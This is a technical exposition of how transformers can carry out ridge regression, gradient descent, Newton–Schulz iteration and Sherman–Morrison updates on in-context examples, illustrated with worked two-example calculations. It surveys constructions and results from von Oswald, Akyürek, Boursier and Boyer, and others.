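# Transformers that run ridge regression, gradient descent and Newton's method on in-context examples

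## In-context regression and the algorithms that solve it

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of vectors, its tokens, and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which updates every token with information from the others. Large language models such as GPT-3 are transformers. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes. After training the weights stay fixed, but the network can still perform a new task by predicting from examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. For example, if a prompt lists a few French words with their English translations and ends in a French word without one, GPT-3 can supply the missing translation. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, writes in-context learning as ŷ = T_θ(C, x), where T is the transformer, θ its weights, C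 a context of labelled examples, x a new input and ŷ the prediction. Inside the network, only the activations, the intermediate vectors in the layers, change from one prompt to the next.

Any learning must then happen within a single forward pass, from prompt to output. Several research groups have proposed that this pass in effect runs a familiar statistical algorithm on the examples. The idea is easier to test on linear regression than on natural language, because the best possible answer and the methods for reaching it are well known for regression, but nobody can specify them for a language prompt.

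### The task

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, set up the task that most of this research uses. Each prompt begins with a random weight vector w in d dimensions, which the prompt does not include. Random inputs x₁, …, xₙ receive labels yᵢ = wᵀxᵢ, in some versions with noise added, and the prompt is the sequence (x₁, y₁, …, xₙ, yₙ, x_query). The labelled pairs are the context examples and the final unlabelled input is the query, for which the network should output wᵀx_query. Every prompt has a fresh w, so the network has to estimate it, in effect, from the examples. (The word "weights" has two senses here. The network's weights θ are the same for every prompt, while the regression weights w belong to one prompt only.)

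Training minimizes the squared error of the predictions over millions of such prompts. Garg and colleagues count the error at every position, so the network must predict y₂ after one example, y₃ after two, and so on. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, count only the error at the final query. The choice matters because, as *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) points out, many regression algorithms make the same prediction once the context is long enough, so the early predictions reveal more about what the network is doing.

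Studies also differ in their training distribution, the distribution of regression problems on which the network trains. Garg and colleagues use standard Gaussian inputs and weights in 20 dimensions without noise. Von Oswald and colleagues mostly use 10 dimensions and inputs uniform between −1 and 1. *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) adds noise to the labels in some experiments. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes inputs that vary far more in some directions than in others. These details determine which prediction is best and how hard it is to compute.

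A prompt small enough to work by hand has two examples in two dimensions: x₁ = (1, 0) with y₁ = 1, and x₂ = (0, 2) with y₂ = 2. The query is (1, 1). Let X be the matrix whose rows are the inputs and y the vector of labels. Two quantities then summarize the examples:

S = XᵀX = diag(1, 4) and Xᵀy = (1, 4).

Each algorithm below computes its regression weights from these two quantities alone.

### Two ways to write the prompt

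A transformer needs vectors of equal length, but an input x has d entries and a label y has one. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) describe the two usual solutions in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*. One puts each pair into a single token (x, y) and gives the query a zero in the label slot. The two-point prompt becomes the three tokens (1, 0, 1), (0, 2, 2) and (1, 1, 0). The prediction appears in the label slot of the last token after the final layer. The other format alternates inputs and labels and fills the unused entries with zeros. The same prompt becomes the five tokens (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1), (0, 2, 0), (0, 0, 2) and (1, 1, 0).

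The one-token format gives a single layer of linear attention (attention without the softmax function, defined below) the products used in regression. If Z is the matrix with these tokens as its columns, the layer depends on the examples only through ZZᵀ. The order of the examples therefore makes no difference, as *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers* (2025) notes. One block of ZZᵀ is Xᵀy, and another is XᵀX plus a term from the query.

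Garg and colleagues use alternating input and label tokens, which are closer to the way text reaches a language model. This format makes gradient descent harder to implement in the first layer, because it needs the products yᵢxᵢ and no token holds both factors. *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (2023) gives a heuristic argument that a single attention layer is therefore unlikely to implement even one step. Von Oswald and colleagues prove that if the tokens also carry positional encodings, entries that mark each token's place in the sequence, one extra attention layer can restore the one-token format by copying every label next to its input. When they trained a two-layer network on alternating tokens, its error matched that of one step of gradient descent rather than two, which is consistent with the first layer being used for copying. Estimates of the number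 of algorithm steps based on the number of layers therefore have to allow for layers used this way.

### Inside a transformer layer

Attention is the only part of a layer that moves information between tokens. From each token hᵢ it computes three vectors by matrix multiplication: a query vector qᵢ, a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. (The query vector is a different thing from the query input of the regression problem.) To update token j, the layer scores every token i by the inner product kᵢᵀqⱼ and adds up the values according to the scores. Softmax attention, the standard kind, first turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

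aᵢⱼ = exp(kᵢᵀqⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(kᵣᵀqⱼ), output = Σᵢ aᵢⱼvᵢ.

Most implementations also divide the scores by the square root of the key's length, to keep them in a moderate range. Linear attention leaves the exponential and the normalization out:

output = (1/n) Σᵢ (kᵢᵀqⱼ) vᵢ.

The difference is easy to see on the two-point prompt. Suppose the keys are the inputs x₁ and x₂, the values are their labels, and the query vector is (1, 1). The scores are 1 and 2. Linear attention gives (1·1 + 2·2)/2 = 2.5. Softmax attention gives weights of about 0.27 and 0.73 and an output of 1.73. If the query doubles to (2, 2), the linear output doubles to 5, as a linear function of the query should, while the softmax output creeps up to 1.88. It can never leave the interval between the two labels, because it is an average of them. Softmax attention can get around this with further heads and layers, but linear attention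 suits regression more directly, and von Oswald and colleagues use it for their one-layer gradient descent construction. (A construction is an explicit choice of weights, with a proof that the network then computes a given algorithm exactly or within a stated error.)

The output of a linear attention layer is a cubic polynomial in the entries of its input tokens, so a stack of L layers computes a polynomial of degree at most 3ᴸ. The least-squares solution involves a matrix inverse, which is not a polynomial, so a finite stack can only approximate it over a range of prompts.

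A layer usually has several attention heads, which run in parallel with separate matrices before the layer combines their outputs. Many of these networks also have a causal mask, which stops each token from using later ones. When input and label tokens alternate, the mask allows training at every position, since without it the network could copy the label it should predict.

Three other parts complete the layer:

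- The feed-forward layer acts on each token separately. It multiplies the token by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies by a second matrix.
- Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a token's entries and divides by their standard deviation. This steadies training, but it also removes the token's overall scale, which in regression carries information.
- The residual connection adds the output of each part to its input. A layer therefore computes a change to the tokens, and an unnormalized copy of earlier results survives alongside.

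The comparison with iterative algorithms looks natural mainly because of the residual connection. An iterative algorithm adds a correction to its current estimate at each step, just as each residual layer adds an update to its input.

### Least squares and ridge regression

Ordinary least squares picks the regression weights with the smallest squared error ‖y − Xw‖² on the examples. With fewer examples than dimensions, many weight vectors fit perfectly, and the convention is to take the shortest. The formula for both cases is

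w_LS = S⁺Xᵀy,

where S⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, which equals the ordinary inverse when S has one. In the two-point prompt it gives (1/1, 4/4) = (1, 1) and predicts 1 + 1 = 2 for the query.

Ridge regression adds a penalty on long weight vectors. It minimizes ‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖², and its solution is

w_ridge = (S + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy.

With λ = 1, the two-point prompt gives weights (0.5, 0.8) and a prediction of 1.3. The penalty halves the first weight but reduces the second by only a fifth, because the second input is twice as long and so constrains its weight more strongly.

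Ridge regression looks like a worse answer here, since (1, 1) fits both examples exactly. Whether it is worse depends on where the labels came from. Suppose the entries of w are independent Gaussian draws with mean zero and variance τ², and each label is wᵀxᵢ plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². Under squared error, the best prediction for any query is the average of the true answer given everything in the prompt. The true answer is wᵀx_query, which is linear in w, so that average equals ŵᵀx_query, where ŵ is the mean of w given the examples. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of w given the examples is proportional to

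exp(−‖y − Xw‖²/2σ²) · exp(−‖w‖²/2τ²).

The first factor comes from the noise and the second from the prior, the distribution of w before any example arrives. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −2σ² turns this, up to a constant, into

‖y − Xw‖² + (σ²/τ²)‖w‖².

The most probable w therefore minimizes the ridge objective with λ = σ²/τ². The best prediction uses the mean of w, which is also its most probable value because the density is Gaussian. *A flexible empirical Bayes approach to multiple linear regression* (2022) makes this equality explicit. With other priors, the mean and the most probable value generally differ, and penalized regression then no longer gives the best prediction.

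Setting λ = 1 means assuming that the noise has the same variance as the weights, and under that assumption 1.3 is a better guess than 2. As the noise shrinks to zero, so does λ, and the ridge solution becomes the least-squares solution, or the shortest one if there are several. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026) shows that a completely flat prior also leads to least squares.

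Training minimizes squared error, and when the weights and noise are Gaussian, the ridge prediction is the only one that achieves the minimum. Any network that trains well on such prompts will therefore predict almost as ridge regression does, whatever algorithm it uses internally. This makes it hard for researchers to infer the algorithm from the predictions.

### Gradient descent and Newton–Schulz iteration

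Neither formula says how to obtain the inverse. Gradient descent avoids it. Starting from w₀ = 0, it repeatedly moves the estimate in the direction that lowers the squared error fastest:

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η(Swₖ − Xᵀy),

where η is the step size. (Many papers divide the loss by the number of examples, which only rescales η.) Along a direction in which S has eigenvalue s, each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηs. The step size has to suit the largest eigenvalue, or the error grows, and progress along the smallest one is then slow. Even with the best fixed step size, 2/(s_max + s_min), the error shrinks per step only by the factor (κ − 1)/(κ + 1). Here κ is the condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of S (the smallest nonzero one, if S has no inverse). Reaching a relative error ε takes on the order of κ·log(1/ε) steps. The two-point prompt has κ = 4 and a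 best step size of 0.4, and 28 steps bring the error down to a millionth. With κ = 100 the same accuracy takes 691.

Newton–Schulz iteration computes the inverse itself, using only multiplication and subtraction:

Mₖ₊₁ = 2Mₖ − MₖSMₖ, with weights wₖ = MₖXᵀy.

Pan and Schreiber, in *An Improved Newton Iteration for the Generalized Inverse of a Matrix*, trace the method to Schulz, who proposed it in 1933, and credit Ben-Israel and Cohen with the proof that it also finds pseudo-inverses. It works because of one identity, which follows from multiplying out the update:

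I − Mₖ₊₁S = (I − MₖS)².

The left side measures how far M is from inverting S, and every step squares it. An error of 0.01 becomes 0.0001 and then 0.00000001, so the number of correct digits doubles each time. Fu and colleagues put the number of steps on the order of log κ + log log(1/ε). The log κ term covers the early steps, when the product MS is still close to zero in the direction of the smallest eigenvalue and roughly doubles per step. The log log(1/ε) term covers the later steps, when squaring shrinks the error quickly.

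If Newton–Schulz starts from M₀ = ηI, its weights after k steps equal those of gradient descent after 2ᵏ steps with step size η. On the two-point prompt, 5 Newton–Schulz steps therefore give the same weights as 32 gradient descent steps. At κ = 100, Newton–Schulz needs 10 steps to get further than gradient descent does in 691.

Fu and colleagues start instead from M₀ = αS. They give the scale as α = 2/‖SSᵀ‖, but Pan and Schreiber require α to be strictly smaller than that. The boundary value fails on the two-point prompt. It gives M₀ = diag(1/8, 1/2), and the first update changes the second diagonal entry to 2·½ − ½·4·½ = 0, where it stays. The iteration converges for any smaller positive α.

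Newton–Schulz takes fewer steps than gradient descent, but each step requires more arithmetic because it multiplies whole matrices, while a gradient step multiplies a matrix by a vector. Pan and Schreiber concede that conventional methods need fewer operations overall, and recommend the iteration for parallel machines, on which matrix products are fast. Similarly, a transformer does much of its work in parallel within a layer, but its depth limits how many sequential steps it can take, so the number of steps matters most.

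The table gives the results on the two-point prompt, with η = 0.4 and M₀ = 0.4·I, for the original query and a second one.

| Method | Regression weights | Prediction at (1, 1) | Prediction at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | (0.5, 0.8) | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Gradient descent, 1 step | (0.4, 1.6) | 2 | 0.4 |
| Gradient descent, 2 steps | (0.64, 0.64) | 1.28 | 0.64 |
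| Newton–Schulz, 1 step | (0.64, 0.64) | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| Newton–Schulz, 2 steps | (0.87, 0.87) | 1.74 | 0.87 |

### Four questions about a network and an algorithm

The claim that a transformer "performs gradient descent" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

A construction shows only that suitable weights exist. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) distinguish the claim that some weights make a transformer equivalent to gradient descent on a given task from the claim that ordinary language-model training produces such weights. They object that researchers have argued for the first claim but written as if they had shown the second. In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) similarly distinguish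 what a transformer can express from what it learns from random regression problems.

Akyürek and colleagues measure how closely two predictors agree by the squared difference between their predictions, averaged over random prompts and queries. The averaging is necessary because predictors with different weights can agree, or nearly agree, at a single query. At the query (1, 1), for example, one step of gradient descent gives the same prediction as least squares, and two steps come within 0.02 of ridge regression, but at (1, 0) the differences are clear. No set of queries can distinguish methods that end at the same weights, such as direct inversion and a long run of gradient descent or Newton's method.

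Algorithms that reach the same solution differ in their intermediate steps, so researchers compare the network's layers with an algorithm's successive estimates. They also use probes, small auxiliary models that try to recover a quantity such as Xᵀy from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it. In tests of in-context learning, *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) reports that probes identified the task with 100% accuracy, while interventions on the activations at any single position transferred the task in 0% of cases.

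Testing whether the trained weights themselves carry out the algorithm requires either comparing them directly with a construction or changing an intermediate quantity and checking that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. A comparison of weights has to ignore differences that don't change the function. In linear attention, for instance, doubling one matrix product and halving another can leave the function the same. Evidence from these tests is the scarcest kind. According to *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), most studies infer the algorithm from inputs and outputs or from theoretical constructions, and do not examine the model's internals. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes the mechanism as unsettled even for the function classes on which in-context learning succeeds. It cites transformers trained on in-context least squares that failed when the distribution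 of prompts shifted, whereas the least-squares formula holds for any inputs.

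## One gradient descent step in one attention layer

Gradient descent updates a vector of regression weights, but a prompt has tokens only for inputs and labels. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore update the labels instead. Their Proposition 1 gives explicit matrices that make a single head of linear attention perform one exact gradient step on all the context examples at once.

### Changing the labels instead of the weights

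Written out example by example, a gradient step of size η on the loss ½‖Xw − y‖² from starting weights w₀ adds

Δw = −η Σᵢ (w₀ᵀxᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

to the weights. The error on example i is then

(w₀ + Δw)ᵀxᵢ − yᵢ = w₀ᵀxᵢ − (yᵢ − Δwᵀxᵢ).

The right side is the error of the old weights when the label is yᵢ − Δwᵀxᵢ. Adding Δw to the weights therefore has the same effect on every error, and so on the loss, as keeping the weights and subtracting Δwᵀxᵢ from each label. If w₀ is zero, the new label is the residual, which is the old label minus the updated weights' prediction.

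For the token at position j, the amount to subtract is

Δwᵀxⱼ = −η Σᵢ (w₀ᵀxᵢ − yᵢ)(xᵢᵀxⱼ).

Each term multiplies a number from example i by the inner product of two inputs. Linear attention computes sums of this form, with the number as the value and the two inputs as the key and the query.

### The four matrices

A linear attention layer adds P Σᵢ vᵢ(kᵢᵀqⱼ) to token eⱼ. Here kᵢ = W_K eᵢ, qⱼ = W_Q eⱼ and vᵢ = W_V eᵢ, and the projection matrix P acts on the finished sum. (P also absorbs the factor 1/n from the earlier definition.) The tokens are pairs e = (x, y). Written in blocks, with a semicolon between rows, the construction is

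W_K = W_Q = [I 0; 0 0], W_V = [0 0; w₀ᵀ −1], P = ηI.

The key and query matrices keep the input and delete the label, so kᵢᵀqⱼ = xᵢᵀxⱼ. The value matrix puts the current error in the label slot, vᵢ = (0, w₀ᵀxᵢ − yᵢ). The layer therefore leaves every input unchanged and adds −Δwᵀxⱼ to every label, as required. Von Oswald and colleagues average the loss over the examples, so their P is (η/n)I. They also allow vector labels, in which case w₀ is a matrix.

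The query token starts as (x_query, −w₀ᵀx_query) and goes through the same update, which changes its label slot to −(w₀ + Δw)ᵀx_query. This is the new prediction with the wrong sign, because the layer turns each label into "label minus prediction" and the query has no label. Multiplying by −1 at the end corrects the sign.

On the two-point prompt, let w₀ be zero and η = 0.25. The scores for the query (1, 1) are 1 and 2, as before, and apart from the sign the layer computes

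0.25·(1·1 + 2·2) = 1.25.

Gradient descent gives the same number, since its weights after one step are 0.25·(1, 4) = (0.25, 1).

A second layer with the same matrices takes the second step. Its value matrix now acts on the changed labels and produces w₀ᵀxᵢ − (yᵢ − Δwᵀxᵢ), which is the error of the updated weights, so the layer computes the gradient at the new point. The label slots develop as follows:

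| | Label slot of (1, 0) | Label slot of (0, 2) | Label slot of the query | Weights in gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| After layer 1 | 0.75 | 0 | −1.25 | (0.25, 1) |
| After layer 2 | 0.5625 | 0 | −1.4375 | (0.4375, 1) |

The second example contributes nothing more after one layer because a step of 0.25 happens to remove the whole error in its direction. The remaining error on the first label shrinks by a quarter per layer, and the prediction rises gradually from 1.4375 towards 2.

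### Keeping the query out of the keys

So far the sum over i has included only the context examples. Ordinary attention would also include the query token, whose value would be w₀ᵀx_query − (−w₀ᵀx_query) = 2w₀ᵀx_query. This would add 2η(w₀ᵀx_query)‖x_query‖² to the query's label slot. The extra term doesn't depend on the examples, and it makes the prediction cubic in the query. It disappears if the layer leaves the query out of the keys and values, or if the starting weights w₀ are zero. Von Oswald and colleagues report that w₀ is zero in their trained networks if training starts from small attention weights.

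Zero starting weights are enough for only one layer. After the first layer of the example, the query's label slot is −1.25. If the second layer includes the query among its keys and values, the query's value is 1.25 and its score with itself is 2, so the slot gains 0.25·1.25·2 = 0.625 and the prediction falls from 1.4375 to 0.8125. Ahn and colleagues therefore mask the query out of the keys and values in every layer, and they prove that L layers then reproduce L gradient steps from zero weights, for any L.

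Their version is also more general because it replaces the identity block in the key and query matrices' product, W_KᵀW_Q, with a matrix A, which may differ from layer to layer. If A is symmetric, the layer multiplies the gradient by A, which is preconditioned gradient descent. A good choice of A can save many steps. With A = diag(1, ¼) and η = 1, a single layer solves the two-point prompt exactly, because this A is the inverse of XᵀX. But A is part of the network's weights, so it is the same for every prompt, while XᵀX changes with the examples. A fixed A can suit inputs typical of the training distribution, but it cannot be the inverse of XᵀX for every prompt.

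### What the construction leaves free

The four matrices are one choice among many. Written out in full, the update of token j is

P W_V (Σᵢ eᵢeᵢᵀ) W_KᵀW_Q eⱼ,

so only the products PW_V and W_KᵀW_Q affect the result, and a factor s can move from one product to the other. In a one-layer network even parts of these products are irrelevant. The prediction comes from the label slot alone, so the upper rows of PW_V could contain anything. The query's label slot starts at zero, so the last column of W_KᵀW_Q has no effect on it either. With more layers the upper rows matter, since nonzero entries there change the inputs as well as the labels (GD++, a faster variant of gradient descent, uses this to make the problem better conditioned).

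The idea of treating attention as a way of computing weights is older. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, which von Oswald and colleagues build on, regroup the sum in linear attention:

Σᵢ vᵢ(kᵢᵀq) = (Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q.

The matrix in brackets depends only on the context, and the layer applies it to the query vector as a weight matrix. Schlag and colleagues identify it with the "fast weights" that Schmidhuber proposed in the early 1990s, where a network with slowly learned weights writes the weights of another network by adding products of this kind. In the two-point example, the label row of this matrix times P is −(0.25, 1), the negative of the regression weights after one step. The computation therefore contains the weight vector implicitly, although no token holds it.

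Schlag and colleagues also point out that the pairs stored in such a memory interfere with one another if the keys are not orthogonal, and that a space of d dimensions has room for only d orthogonal keys. In regression terms, a single gradient step with η = 1 is exact when the inputs are orthogonal and of length one, and generally inexact otherwise. Their remedy is the delta rule of Widrow and Hoff from 1960, which goes through the pairs in order and adds β(v − Wk)kᵀ to the matrix W, where β is a step size. It stores only the difference between the new value and the one that W already returns for that key. A review, *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025), derives the rule as a gradient step on the squared error of the newest pair alone. A linear attention layer instead takes one step on all pairs together.

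### A gradient step from general-purpose operations

Akyürek and colleagues also take one example at a time, but with a very different construction. They keep the standard transformer layer, with softmax, feed-forward part and layer normalization, and first show that such a layer can perform any one of four operations:

- mov copies entries from one token to the same or a later token.
- mul multiplies two matrices stored within a token.
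- div divides some entries of a token by the absolute value of another.
- aff applies a linear map to entries of a token and adds a constant.

Their Theorem 1 chains these operations into a gradient step on the ridge loss of one example, (wᵀxᵢ − yᵢ)² + λ‖w‖². The tokens alternate between inputs and labels, so the chain begins by copying xᵢ into the token that holds yᵢ. It then computes wᵀxᵢ, subtracts yᵢ, multiplies the error by xᵢ, writes w, adds the penalty term λw, and takes the step to obtain the new weights w′. Two more operations copy w′ to the query and multiply it by the query input. These nine operations take nine layers, whatever the dimension d. Every intermediate result is a number or a vector, so the tokens need a width proportional to d. The chain doesn't use div, which the ridge regression construction needs. The appendix prints the penalty term λw with a minus sign, which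 would lengthen the weights instead of shrinking them, but the update stated in the theorem has the correct sign.

Here a token explicitly contains the weight vector. On the two-point prompt with λ = 0 and a matching step size, the chain moves the weights from (0, 0) to (0.25, 0) after the first example and to (0.25, 1) after the second. This matches the result of the single linear attention layer only because the two inputs are orthogonal.

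The theorem states that the output equals the gradient-descent prediction, but the proof multiplies only approximately. It relies on GeLU, the smooth nonlinear function in the feed-forward layers, and the identity

ab ≈ √(π/2)·(GeLU(a + b) − GeLU(a) − GeLU(b)),

which holds for small a and b. For a = b = 0.1 it gives 0.0099 instead of 0.01. For a = 1 and b = 2 it gives 0.25 instead of 2, so the network has to scale the numbers down beforehand and up again afterwards. Akyürek and colleagues note that this can be as accurate as the system's numerical precision allows. The softmax, for its part, does no arithmetic on the regression data. Position codes make one score so large that nearly all the attention goes to a single token, and the layer uses this to fetch its entries.

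One pass over n examples takes a number of layers proportional to n. At nine layers per example, a pass over the 40-example prompts in Akyürek and colleagues' experiments would take 360 layers, but their largest networks had 16. The theorem gives an upper bound on the depth that a gradient step requires, and is unlikely to describe what those networks do. Von Oswald and colleagues' layer processes all 40 examples at once, but it has no softmax.

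### Softmax attention on long prompts

Putting the softmax back into that layer turns its output into an average of the labels, but with enough examples the difference from linear attention can disappear. Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, which first appeared in December 2025, consider a single softmax layer whose context tokens are independent draws from one distribution. If this distribution is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Γ, the output for a query token z approaches

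VΓUz, where U = W_KᵀW_Q and V is the value matrix,

as the number of examples grows. This is linear in z, and linear attention with the 1/n factor has the same limit.

This holds because the tokens are Gaussian. Softmax weights each token t in proportion to exp(tᵀUz), which in the limit multiplies the token density by the same factor. Completing the square shows that the product is again a Gaussian with covariance Γ, but its mean moves from 0 to ΓUz. The layer outputs V times that mean. *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* (2026) uses the same shift to extend a result about linear attention to softmax attention.

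In-context regression with Gaussian inputs meets the condition, because w is fixed within a prompt and the token (x, wᵀx) is therefore Gaussian with mean zero. When the layer uses the inputs as keys and queries and the labels as values, the limit is wᵀΣx_query, where Σ is the covariance of the inputs. This equals the correct answer, wᵀx_query, if Σ = I. Otherwise, including Σ⁻¹ in the key–query product corrects it. Boursier and Boyer also prove that, with long enough prompts, training from a suitable small starting point brings the softmax layer's error as close to the optimum as desired.

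How long the prompt must be depends on the attention scores. For mean-zero tokens with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, Boursier and Boyer bound the mean squared difference between the layer and its limit by a constant times ln(n)/n^(c/σ²), where n is the number of examples, σ ≥ 1 measures the spread of the tokens, and c depends on the dimension and the network's weights. The exponent can be small, and a rough calculation shows why. If the scores are Gaussian with variance s², softmax effectively averages over only n·exp(−s²) examples. With standard Gaussian inputs as keys and queries, s² is about d, the input dimension. Softmax then averages over about 7 examples out of 1,000 in 5 dimensions, and one in 500 million in 20 dimensions, so in the latter case the layer would average only a handful of labels on any realistic prompt.

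A network can avoid this with smaller scores. The limit depends only on the product VΓU, so shrinking U and enlarging V by the same factor does not change it. *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers* (2026) uses small scores to imitate linear attention without relying on Gaussian tokens. When the scores sᵢ are close to zero, the softmax weights are approximately

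1/n + (sᵢ − s̄)/n,

where s̄ is the average score. On the two-point prompt, scaling the scores down to 0.01 and 0.02 gives an output of 1.5025. Subtracting the average label, 1.5, and dividing by 0.01 leaves 0.25, while linear attention gives 2.5. The missing 2.25 is the average score times the average label. The construction therefore needs one softmax layer to collect averages and a second to apply the small scores, and then a number of feed-forward layers that grows with log n. For long prompts of mean-zero tokens both averages tend to zero and no correction is necessary. In either case the useful signal is a small difference between nearly equal numbers, which the network has to magnify.

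Boursier and Boyer compared trained linear and softmax attention layers in 5 dimensions with noisy labels. Linear attention had a lower error at every prompt length they tried, and the gap narrowed as prompts got longer.

The Gaussian assumption matters even for infinitely long prompts. With von Oswald and colleagues' uniform inputs between −1 and 1, the softmax-weighted mean of an input entry with score coefficient a is coth(a) − 1/a, where linear attention gives a/3. The two nearly agree at a = 1 (0.31 and 0.33), but at a = 3 they are 0.67 and 1. Clustered data produce a larger departure. Gabet, Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures*, show that if the tokens come from several Gaussian clusters with a common covariance and means mₖ, the limit is

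VΓUz + V Σₖ αₖ(z) mₖ.

The weights αₖ(z) come from a softmax over the clusters and depend on the query, so the layer can select the cluster relevant to it. Linear attention combines the clusters in fixed proportions. Gabet and colleagues prove that two softmax heads can be optimal for removing noise from such data, while linear attention remains far from optimal with any number of heads.

### Softmax attention as a kernel gradient step

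On short prompts, softmax attention may still correspond to gradient descent, but on a different model. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, work this out for classification. Their network has one layer with one head. The inputs have length one, the labels are vectors with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and the loss is cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting class probabilities. A gradient step from zero weights then gives each class a score at the query, collected in the vector

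(η/n) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢᵀx_query).

The gradient has a second term that adds the same amount to every class's score, so it cancels when the network converts scores to probabilities.

Kernel gradient descent replaces the inner product with a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. This amounts to fitting a linear model on transformed inputs. The relevant kernel here is the radial basis function exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls off with distance. For inputs of length one it equals exp(xᵀx′/σ²) times a constant, and these are the exponentials in softmax attention. Softmax also divides by their sum. Dragutinović and colleagues treat this division as part of the step size, which becomes

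η = c·n / Σᵢ k(xᵢ, x_query)

for a constant c. The step is smaller when many examples lie close to the query.

They trained such layers on prompts with 100 examples of 5 classes in 5 dimensions. With c and σ fitted, the kernel step closely matched the trained softmax layer's loss and probability of the correct class on each prompt. In some training runs, the layer instead learned to attend to the most distant examples and rule out their classes. Kernel descent with a constant step size was about as accurate as the softmax layer but had a higher loss. When they fixed σ at 1 instead of fitting it, the adaptive step size helped little, so most of softmax's advantage over linear attention on this task came from fitting the kernel's width.

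This is a gradient step only in a loose sense, because every query has its own step size, whereas an ordinary step produces one new function that can be evaluated at any query. Apart from the constant c, the formula is the Nadaraya–Watson estimator of 1964, an average of the labels weighted by similarity to the query, which can be defined without gradients. The formula also applies to regression with squared error, where a kernel step from zero has the same form, but the output is then c times an average of the labels, so it stays bounded however large the query becomes. This bound does little harm in classification, because only the differences between class scores matter.

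Softmax attention can compute normalized gradient descent exactly for another loss. In *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, Zhang and Cao (2026) consider labels of ±1 that a linear rule assigns without noise, and the loss Σᵢ exp(−yᵢθᵀxᵢ) for a weight vector θ. The negative gradient is the sum of the vectors yᵢxᵢ, each multiplied by exp(−yᵢθᵀxᵢ). Dividing it by the loss gives a softmax-weighted average of those vectors, which one attention layer computes at any prompt length. Zhang and Cao store θ in its own token and mask that token from the keys, as Ahn and colleagues do with the query. L softmax layers then produce exactly the first L steps of the descent.

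## Ways to compute ridge regression in a transformer

The ridge solution is A⁻¹Xᵀy, where A = XᵀX + λI. Attention can compute Xᵀy in one layer, but a transformer has no built-in operation for inverting a matrix. It can build A⁻¹ from scalar divisions, which layer normalization provides, or approximate it using multiplication alone. On the two-point prompt with λ = 1, A is diag(2, 5), its inverse is diag(1/2, 1/5), and the prediction at (1, 1) is 1.3.

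### One example at a time

The matrix A is the sum of λI and one term xᵢxᵢᵀ per example. When A gains such a term, the Sherman–Morrison formula of 1950 gives the new inverse from the old one:

(A + xxᵀ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ − (A⁻¹x)(A⁻¹x)ᵀ / (1 + xᵀA⁻¹x).

The denominator is a single number, so inverting the matrix needs only one division per example. The updates start from I/λ, the inverse of λI, which equals I for the two-point prompt. For x₁ = (1, 0), the denominator is 2, and the inverse becomes diag(1/2, 1). For x₂ = (0, 2), the denominator is 5, and the second diagonal entry falls from 1 to 1 − 4/5, which gives diag(1/2, 1/5). Multiplying this matrix by Xᵀy = (1, 4) gives the ridge weights (0.5, 0.8).

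Akyürek and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that a standard transformer with causal softmax attention can carry out one Sherman–Morrison update in a constant number of layers. The proof chains about a dozen of the simple operations used in their gradient descent construction, with one layer for each. The theorem covers a single example, so for n examples the network has to repeat the update in n stacked groups of layers and keep a running sum of yᵢxᵢ. A 40-example prompt therefore takes hundreds of layers, similar to their gradient descent construction. One pass of Sherman–Morrison updates reaches the ridge solution whatever the order of the examples, whereas the estimate after one pass of gradient descent depends on that order.

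This construction needs a wide transformer because a token has to store the whole d × d inverse. The diagonal entries aren't enough, since a third input such as (1, 1) would put −0.06 in both off-diagonal entries. The layout in the appendix uses 3d² + 5d + 3 entries per token, or 235 in 8 dimensions, not counting scratch space. Some trained networks with a width of 16 predict much as ridge regression does in 8 dimensions, so they cannot be using this layout.

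The division relies on layer normalization, which divides a token by the standard deviation of its entries. To compute y/c for a positive c, the network arranges the entries as

(Nc, y/M, −Nc − y/M, 0, …, 0),

where N and M are large constants. Their mean is zero, and the two large entries almost entirely determine the standard deviation, which is about Nc√(2/D) in a token of width D. Normalization divides y/M by this number, and multiplying by known constants then leaves y/c. In the second update above, the network has to divide 4 by 5. With N = 100 and M = 1 it gets 0.797, and with M = 100 it gets 0.79997.

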